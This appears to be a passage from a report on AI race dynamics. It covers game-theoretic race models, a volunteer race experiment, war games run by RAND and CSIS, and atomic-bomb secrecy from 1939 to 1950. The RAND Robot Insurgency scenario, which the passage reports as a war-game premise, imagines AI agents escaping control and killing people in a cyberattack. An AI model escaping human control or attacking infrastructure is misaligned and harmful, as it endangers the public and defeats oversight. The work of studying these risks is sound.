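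The curse of too much information is therefore a feature of highly decisive races. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues also proved that private information never makes a race safer, on average, than complete ignorance. A government that tests its own country's models in secret gains this kind of information, because it learns how strong it is and its rival does not. In the model, a state that finds itself weak then takes more risks and a strong one takes fewer, but on average the reduction in risk is no larger than the increase.

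Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low early in a field's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher once researchers can predict the results of extra effort. AI companies can forecast fairly well what more computing power will do for an existing method, but a new method can still change which company leads. News of a capability may also change m, because once an approach is known to work, copying it depends less on luck.

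The researchers chose historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it. Their example of close rivals with public information is the space race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. This case fits the model reasonably well. Their example of close rivals with private information is South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret and did not provoke a race. South Africa is an odd example of a close contest, because the two superpowers had possessed nuclear weapons for decades.

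### Enmity and states that fall behind

When enmity is below 1, a state gains something from a rival's safe victory. Its best choice becomes s_i = (1 − η)·s_j + 1/(m × P(j wins)), so it is more careful if its rival is careful. For equally capable states this simplifies to s = 2/(m·η), again with a maximum of 1, so safety depends on the product of enmity and decisiveness. At m = 4, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the risk. At m = 10, the same change only reduces it from 80 to 60 percent.

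Enmity (η) can be high because two states are bitter rivals, or because the technology would give the winner much more power. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even bitter rivals are unlikely to take grave risks to be first to build the next generation of tanks, since losing that race would do them little harm. For AI, η is low if officials expect the winner to gain a few months of better espionage, and close to 1 if they expect it to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

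A wide gap between the leader and the laggard may be less reliably safe than the example suggests. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race that unfolds over time. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it finds that a wider gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A laggard that does not mind losing can let the leader finish safely, but one that dreads the leader's victory as much as a disaster has little to lose by rushing.

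The same danger exists in the worked example, where the laggard cut its safety level from 1/2 to 1/3 when the gap opened. Total risk fell only because the laggard rarely won and its project could do no harm if it lost. But a state can cause an accident while testing a technology even if it loses the race, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the loser's safety matters. If it matters as much as the winner's, each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only half the benefit. At m = 4 and η = 1, equally capable states then cut their safety level from 1/2 to 1/4, and the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent.

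### Races in which states can respond

In the models described so far, each side chooses its safety level once, but a real government can slow down, watch its rival and speed up again. In two papers about competing firms, the economists Fudenberg and Koh studied how far this helps. They think their analysis may also apply to the United States and China.

The later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause up to a maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, which is a fraction of the maximum speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's technology stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise at rate α as its own technology improves and fall at rate β as its rival's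 improves.

Whether the firms can restrain themselves depends on how dangerous racing is. If the average hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety research can last. If it is above (1 − g)α, endless racing by both firms is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down temporarily even if its rival kept racing. Between these values, either racing or restraint can persist. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would do better if they slowed down together. But if its rival keeps racing, a leader earns slightly less by slowing down than by racing (0.340 compared with 0.345 times its initial profit rate), so it races too.

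This middle range resembles what some writers call a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Secrecy makes such trust harder to sustain. In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases its technology, so a firm that breaks the agreement can race unseen until then. With g = 0.5 and a six-month delay, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In the middle range, the firms therefore keep to the agreement only if the delay is short enough.

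The earlier paper allows firms to stop but never to restart. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that if firms are too slow to notice that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection can also backfire. If each firm is moderately confident that its rival is rational and not the kind that would never stop, being able to detect a stop quickly tempts it to keep going until it sees the rival stop first. Better monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and only even better monitoring restores it.

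Transparency seems to be dangerous in the older models and mostly helpful in the newer ones. The models differ in what competitors learn. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team learns how strong a rival is and then makes a single choice that it cannot revise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns whether a rival is still holding back and can make its own restraint conditional on that. A leaked test score showing that two countries are level is information about strength, while an inspector's report that a rival has paused a training run is closer to information about conduct. Many real disclosures reveal both, which complicates any general rule about openness.

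### How large the effects might be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how competition among three AI companies affects the length of a "takeoff period" and the chance of catastrophe during it. The period begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, each uses half of its computing power to make its models more capable, and the period lasts 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule instead set the same share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint value, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

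The racing figures are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted how strongly a head start improves a company's odds of winning until racing companies would choose to spend half of their computing power on research. The results are therefore useful mainly for comparing causes. In the model, companies go too fast because they want the prize for leading and because each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. The desire for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk on average, but that share falls to 44 percent if the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead.

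The effect of a head start is this model's equivalent of decisiveness. In the main scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. When Gan halved this sensitivity to a head start, the takeoff period lengthened to about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 49 percent. Doubling the sensitivity raised the chance to 81 percent. The companies responded to better safety research by racing faster, which cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of its benefit.

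In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms move more of the industry's resources from safety to speed as the number of competitors grows. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

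That reasoning could apply to a security agency whose officials think the whole race is a mistake. The same model also complicates a popular proposal to limit the computing power that developers can use. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if there are only a few firms, because the firms spend part of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous if there are many.

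### Whether one side's restraint helps

The models give different results on this because they assume different responses from rivals. According to the University of Chicago article, if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may benefit.

The two-state model supports this view under favourable conditions. For equally capable states with m = 4 and η = 1, the risk of disaster was 50 percent. If one of them visibly commits to complete safety, its rival becomes more likely to win and has less need to take risks, so the rival's best response is to raise its own safety level from 0.5 to about 0.8. The risk of disaster drops to about 14 percent. The committed state wins less often, about 31 percent of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.31 because its victories are now safe. The result depends on a commitment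 that the rival believes and that the state cannot abandon later.

The response is much weaker in Gan's model. When one company cuts its research to the level that a common rule would set, the other two only reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Part of the reason is that every company's research adds to the danger, whoever wins. In the two-state example, a losing project is harmless, so the careful state removes its own share of the danger entirely. AI development seems closer to Gan's version, because a trailing company's model can also escape control or damage a network. Another part of the reason is that, with three competitors, two have made no commitment.

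### The assumptions behind the results

Most of these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker with one goal, but no single company or agency decides how much safety testing a country does. A defence ministry could learn that a rival country is equally advanced and become alarmed while companies carry on as before, or the companies could race one another while the ministry sees no foreign threat. Armstrong and colleagues found that having more teams usually increases the danger and that merging teams would usually reduce it. A government that merged its national companies would have fewer competitors at home, but it might convince a foreign rival that the contest had become military, which would raise enmity.

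The assumption that capability is fixed is a more serious problem for the prediction about security agencies. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat a state's capability as the result of factors such as its wealth and military budget, arguing that technology races are too short for budgets to change much. In their model, news can therefore affect only how careful a state is. Yet the prediction is that agencies will respond to news by spending more, taking control of companies or building their own systems, all of which would change capability. They might also steal a rival's AI model. A state that learned it was level with its rival could try to pull ahead by buying more chips, without changing its safety work. This would be a race in the ordinary sense, but the model cannot represent it. The model also cannot represent a state that stays out of the race, as most countries did with nuclear weapons.

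The models also assume that a disaster hurts everybody, and most assume it hurts everybody equally. This is plausible if an AI system escapes all human control, but an accident with a hacking tool might damage only the state that built it, which would give that state a stronger reason to be careful. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used private risks of this kind, so its results are only indirect evidence about races with a shared danger.

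Tan's *The Suicide Region* draws the opposite lesson from a shared disaster. If a state would suffer equally whether it or its rival caused the disaster, the disaster cancels out in its decision about whether to go first, leaving only the benefit of winning. In the two-state model the disaster does not cancel out, because a careful winner makes it less likely. A government that believes its own developers are more careful than its rival's can therefore tell itself that winning is the safe option.

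Governments may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may be less concerned about one than democracies are. In their model, this difference makes both sides less careful, because a democracy facing a reckless rival cuts its own precautions to keep up.

All of this assumes that competitors know how dangerous their choices are. In the two-state model, a state that chooses a safety level of 0.5 knows that victory would bring a 50 percent chance of disaster. No developer of frontier models has figures like that. If the equally capable states with m = 4 and η = 1 both believed the danger was half as great as it really is, they would see only a 25 percent risk at a safety level of 0.5. They would keep cutting precautions until they believed the risk was 50 percent, as before, but by then they would have no precautions left and disaster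 would be certain. If only one state makes this mistake, it cuts more precautions than its rival and becomes more likely to win.

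## Experiments, surveys and war games

Race models assume that competitors weigh safety against speed and choose whatever serves them best. Researchers have studied how people behave in practice by paying volunteers to compete in a simple race and by having experts and officials act out AI crises.

### A race between paid volunteers

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a study in which pairs of strangers competed online to develop a technology. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The 338 were in their late twenties on average, and 44 percent were South African. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.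 Their instructions were to act as companies competing for "technological supremacy" and did not mention AI or governments.

The race had these rules:

- In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps.
- Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.
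- After the fifth round and every later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average.
- Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied received 50 points each.
- A winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

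These rules give the following expected earnings for a player, in points, if a race lasts exactly nine rounds:

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| The player always chooses Unsafe, the rival never | 109 | 49 | 12 |

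With a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to do much worse than two who always chose Safe. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against a Safe rival won the whole prize, at a risk of only 7 or 10 percent. Cutting corners was unusually tempting because even the smallest lead was certain to win. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, it was not a mistake for both players to choose Unsafe every time.

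### What the volunteers did

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round onwards, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

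The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, whose members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. In a simple comparison, people took more chances when the danger was small, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the analysis accounted for nationality and other traits. The three groups had played on different dates, and 69 percent of the new group was South African, compared with 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent.

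Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their hypotheses, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most favourable version of the analysis, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third if both players had just chosen Safe. The p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. When the researchers left out players' first-round choices, it rose to 0.113. In a simpler analysis, players who were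 ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. One likely reason is that Unsafe choices move players forward, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in the lead.

Patterns that researchers find by exploring their data are weaker evidence than support for hypotheses they registered beforehand, because among many possible patterns some will appear by chance. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons with no real effects, the probability that at least one p-value falls below the 0.05 threshold is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain the rival's influence, which was very strong in several versions of the analysis and resembles the tit-for-tat behaviour that economists have often seen in repeated games. However, the effect narrowly missed the threshold in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered (p = 0.057).

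Even if the pattern is real, the cause is uncertain. Two players in a race influence each other from the start, so a rival's Unsafe choice may be a response to the player's own earlier choices. A computer opponent that chose its moves at random would solve this problem. Every volunteer had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk they would have taken without one. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. It reproduced the broad pattern of results, but they picked its four strategies after seeing the data, so the match is not an independent test.

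Risky choices in the experiment also endangered only the player who made them. A player who always chose Safe could never suffer a setback, and a loser kept a small sum whatever happened to the winner. In a disaster that hurts everybody, caution does not protect a competitor from a reckless rival. People might then see less point in being careful, or they might take more care because they would be endangering others.

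### Public opinion and private remarks

Surveys can reach many more people than experiments of this kind, but usually not the people who would make the decisions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), for example, examines general attitudes to AI and public support for military AI in nine countries. Public opinion can restrain what a government does openly, but it has less influence on an intelligence agency that learns of a capability from a classified briefing and responds in secret.

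Officials' private remarks are closer to the decisions that matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios column about background conversations with senior members of the Biden administration. The officials worried about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but according to the column "every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us". The paper also includes the argument that the US–China race began as a fiction, and that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Both accounts could be true, because officials can base policy on the belief that China is racing even if it is not.

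Neither the nine-country study nor the column measures how security officials react to news of a particular capability. A survey experiment could do this by giving serving officials the same description of an AI model, telling a random half that China already had it, and asking everyone what they would recommend. If the two halves gave different recommendations, the news about China would be the reason.

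### Intelligence Rising

In a war game, people play decision-makers and respond to a crisis as it unfolds. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, which represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects. It may keep either decision secret. A facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice. The teams are heading towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

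Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Universities and student groups provided the players for 16, think tanks and charities for 7, training courses for 6 and AI companies for 4. Another 5 took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Nearly every session included people who worked in AI or AI governance or were training to do so. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not list armed forces or intelligence services among the types of group, and the players came mostly from Europe and the United States.

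Some kinds of behaviour recurred, though the rules often made them easier:

| Behaviour | How often it happened | Relevant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing AI models or research secrets | Among the most common actions in all games | Teams could act in secret and build up "cyber power" |
| States racing through companies they supported | Most games | Companies had more research capacity than states |
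| States racing directly, often after nationalising a company or forming a partnership with one | "A large minority" of games | Nationalisation was harder for the US team than for the Chinese team |
| The side that was behind attacking the leader | "Quite a few" games | Teams had their own conditions for victory |
| Agreeing to slow down or to develop AI jointly | A few games, often with cheating | The facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply |
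| Holding back the most advanced AI at the last moment because it might be unsafe | Never | Dice helped decide whether the AI was safe |

Facilitators explicitly offered teams the option of holding back in almost every game. Some teams did pause development at an earlier stage, which often led to better outcomes. But no team stopped at the end, even though many players already worried about AI safety. This may be partly because the game was about to finish. Unlike a real government, a team that cheats or rushes on the final turn does not have to deal with its rivals' response.

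The rules also largely explain why governments seemed slow and reactive. The designers made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and had companies race ahead unless governments acted early. When the US team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator could require an extra roll of the dice to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The sessions are therefore not evidence that nationalisation is easier in China, because the designers assumed it was.

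The attacks on leaders are more informative, because no rule required the losing side to attack. Players on that side often feared that the winner would permanently impose its values on everybody. In the race models' terms, enmity was very high. The facilitators came to believe that states would need an agreement protecting each other's independence before anybody reached the most advanced AI. They also noticed that building up cyber power was often more destabilising than building up conventional forces, perhaps because teams could do it in secret.

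The players representing the Chinese government and the Chinese company often sat together and planned as one team without being told to. They also tended to take safety at least as seriously as the US team did. This is probably better evidence of what the mostly Western players think about China than of how China would behave. The facilitators found that even American players had difficulty switching between a Democratic and a Republican president.

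All of these findings come from three people who helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper. They completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied heavily on memory, so they use phrases such as "a large minority" instead of counts. They also shared lessons with each other between sessions, so their impressions are not independent. One purpose of the game is to teach players about catastrophic risks from AI, which gives the designers a reason to include many such risks.

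### Crises for a mock National Security Council

RAND has tried to get closer to real decision-makers with its Day After AGI exercises. In the standard two-hour version, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of cabinet-level officials that advises the president. They hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and discuss what to recommend. They then hear about a new development in the crisis and discuss it again.

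One scenario, Two Moonshots, comes close to testing the prediction about security agencies. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. The players first learned from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American AI company believed it had reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

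Players questioned whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Many of their proposals were nonetheless ways to speed up progress. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players' recommendations depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding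 with Beijing.

This is useful evidence that identical news can lead to racing or restraint, depending on what people already believe, but weaker evidence that the news caused either response. Every group heard about the Chinese programme, so there was no comparison group that heard only about the American company. Some players may have arrived wanting more investment in AI and found a reason for it in the scenario.

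Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a companion report also called *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency. It begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and players must respond without knowing who was behind it. In the second half, they learn that AI agents outside anybody's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

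The 50 players in these runs were 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations. All 11 players in one group had government experience, compared with 1 of 12 in another. The officials included former deputy secretaries, and RAND also invited people from the intelligence community and the Pentagon. But RAND looked for people whose jobs involved AI or who had shown an interest in it, so the players may have known more about the technology than the officials who would face a real crisis.

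If China was responsible, players thought the attack would be an act of war and that the United States should move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped control, they wanted to work with China quickly to secure networks and stop the agent from spreading. They saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly prepare to confront China while asking for its help.

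Players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards aggressive action. Smith and colleagues also found support for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might have been compromised. These steps are mainly defensive, so a rival would have less reason to feel threatened by them than by a mobilisation near Taiwan.

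Ten further exercises, with 119 participants, simulated a crisis involving an AI-generated virus. In a third *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) list the capabilities the discussions pointed to, including earlier warning of outbreaks, better monitoring of how dangerous technology spreads, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. A warning about a biological danger can thus expand the role of intelligence agencies even if nobody proposes a biological weapon.

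In Europe, RAND ran three sessions about the misuse of an AI model that had government backing. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that governments had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share. They suggest that governments use public funding and purchasing as leverage to obtain more. A government could gain considerable influence over a developer this way without nationalising it. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

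### Lawmakers and language models as players

On 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives took part in a war game about Chinese cyberattacks, run by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a group from both parties playing the US government in a crisis that begins in the summer of 2027. Defense One (2026), reporting on what was apparently the same game, describes choices about which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. Players also had to decide whether moving US forces would deter China or escalate the crisis, an example of the security dilemma. Reporters had to leave before play began so that the lawmakers could speak more freely, which probably made the discussion more honest but left outsiders with little evidence of what the players chose.

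In one exercise, Beijing was played by an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes an earlier exercise in which a committee of people and a committee made up of OpenAI's GPT-4, without any special training, faced the same crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Language models are convenient players because they are cheap and can repeat a crisis many times. But their choices depend on their training and instructions, so those choices reveal more about the models than about the officials they stand in for. An agent trained on known operations may imitate them well, but investigators never discovered the most successful secret operations, and no past operation can show how Chinese leaders would react to a new kind of AI. The results would matter more directly if governments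 began to take advice from such models in real crises.

### From a game to a real agency

War games are useful for revealing options and disagreements that a mathematical model leaves out. The RAND players wanted to check a company's claims before acting on them, and they saw that blaming the wrong party could turn a potential partner into an enemy. A modeller could add verification and mistaken blame to a race model, and an agency could prepare for both.

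Estimating how often real agencies would race is much harder. RAND has run "hundreds" of these simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*, and Girven, one of the researchers behind the virus exercises, calls the publications about them "a growing body of evidence". But repeating a scenario mostly shows how different groups respond to it. RAND could measure the effect of the news itself by randomly varying one part of the briefing, such as whether China is ahead or behind. Suppose that 30 of 100 groups recommended a government takeover of an AI company when China was behind, and 50 of 100 when it was ahead. The effect would probably be between 7 and 33 percentage points, which is imprecise but clearly more than chance.

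Playing a game can also change people's beliefs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw large shifts in players' views and thought the experience had made transformative AI seem more plausible to the players. This matters when the players are officials. In spring 2025, for example, the Canadian think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. A vivid exercise may help officials prepare, but it is also a kind of capability information and so carries an attention hazard.

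Even a well-designed exercise removes most of the obstacles an agency would face. The players in Two Moonshots who wanted an aggressive response recognised that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures, but in a two-hour discussion they could recommend this without doing it. A real official would need money, legal authority and usually a company's cooperation.

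## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1950

The scientists and officials who built the first atomic bombs had to find money, authority and cooperation during a world war, and they were working from a recent discovery. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Each split releases energy. If it also released two or more neutrons, these could split more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. At the start of 1939 nobody knew whether fission released enough neutrons for this.

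### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

By February 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions for more than five years. On 2 February he warned Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the same suggestion with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. The historian Weart points out in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that the French therefore had every reason to expect Fermi to publish first.

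By mid-March both groups had detected new neutrons, and the French had published the finding. Neither had yet published the number released per fission, which would help determine whether a chain reaction was possible. On 31 March Szilard's circle proposed a scheme to keep that number secret. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who was first, but editors would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed.

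Joliot refused. His group believed in open science, doubted that every laboratory would keep to the agreement, and needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees, and neither Fermi nor Niels Bohr had endorsed it. An American press report had also wrongly credited the Washington group with discovering fission neutrons, so the discovery no longer seemed secret. The refusal partly reflected the trust dilemma in the race models, but the French also thought a bomb was many years away and saw little to gain from restraint. On 22 April *Nature* published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5).

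### Whether the French paper alerted Germany

Weart concludes that this paper set off official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and on 24 April Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the army. They told the army that the first country to use the new explosive would have "an unsurpassable advantage over others", in the translation Plokhy gives in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

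The dates make the paper's role less certain. It came out on a Saturday. Joos seems to have approached the ministry that day, and *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Kant, 2002) traces his letter to a talk by a colleague, Wilhelm Hanle. Harteck and Groth wrote on the Monday. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) reports that the army's head of research had told his staff to collect fission papers after the first French result in March. The April paper may have prompted Harteck, but the March paper is more likely to have caused the army's interest. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge among physicists in 1939, so even secrecy imposed earlier might have achieved little.

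Harteck later gave the need for research funding as a reason for writing his warning. He said in 1967 that German physicists had no support for pure science and that "the War Office had the money".

He waited until 22 August for a favourable reply. After the war began, the army took over the uranium work and called up leading physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. But in December 1941 it began to focus on weapons that could be ready within about nine months, and it soon handed the project back to civilians. Popp and de Klerk estimate that the project employed fewer than a hundred people and cost about two million dollars, a thousandth of what the Americans spent. They argue that the scientists deliberately avoided progress so that politicians would not demand a bomb. Other explanations include poor coordination, low priority and limited resources, which Reed (2025) lists in *Mark Walker,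 Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*. Either way, German officials heard about a possible decisive weapon, pursued it for two years and then lost interest.

### What American physicists withheld

Szilard had more success in 1940 at keeping research secret. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to. German physicists made their own measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. At Princeton, Louis Turner held back a paper that pointed the way to plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists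 before publication.

Weart suggests that publishing the carbon result might have changed the course of the war. Publication could well have helped Germany build a reactor, but a bomb would also have required huge factories, which the German army had decided it could not wait for.

### Why the British report mattered more than Einstein's letter

Szilard sought help from Albert Einstein because he feared a German bomb. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt was dated 2 August 1939 and reached the president in October. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, but it rarely met and did little. As late as April 1940, an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists organise any censorship themselves.

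A British estimate of what a bomb would require had far more effect. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb needed kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235. Others had assumed it would take tons of uranium. The British government formed the MAUD Committee to check their argument. In July 1941 the committee reported that about 25 pounds would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in two or three years, before the expected end of the war. Churchill approved the work. Roosevelt heard about the report in October from his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, and told him to explore the idea.

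The same report reached Moscow that month through a British spy, John Cairncross, but nobody acted on it. The historian David Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow and because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the material was suspiciously good. Beria feared a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. The two governments had the same information within weeks of each other, but only one trusted it and had resources to spare.

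Soviet scientists had tried to interest their government earlier, partly because of a newspaper report. On 5 May 1940 the *New York Times* reported, in a great exaggeration, that Germany had ordered every scientist in the field to work on uranium. A Russian historian at Yale sent the article to his father, the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who campaigned for a uranium programme, and by the end of July the Academy of Sciences had a uranium commission. Two physicists in Kharkiv went further and proposed a bomb. One of them appealed directly to the defence commissar (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Asked to assess the pair's inventions, the Radium Institute (1941) replied that practical use of nuclear energy was "a more or less distant prospect". The military trusted these experts, and their assessment stopped the idea before it reached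 anyone who could fund it.

### Flerov reads a silence

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's anniversary article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. He had a personal reason to notice, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had announced in the American journal *Physical Review* that uranium can split spontaneously. JF Ptak Science Books reports second-hand a Soviet physicist's view that the American silence about this discovery helped convince Moscow that a bomb project existed.

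Flerov was right in 1942 to infer from the absence of published fission research that the United States was building a bomb, but the same inference would have been wrong in 1940. Breit's committee began withholding papers that summer to avoid helping Germany build a bomb. It acted without any government involvement, and the United States had no serious bomb programme at the time.

German physicists seem to have drawn no such conclusion. After the war, British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists. Some of them tried to remember signs of American interest in uranium but could recall only a few minor ones from 1940, as the historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013).

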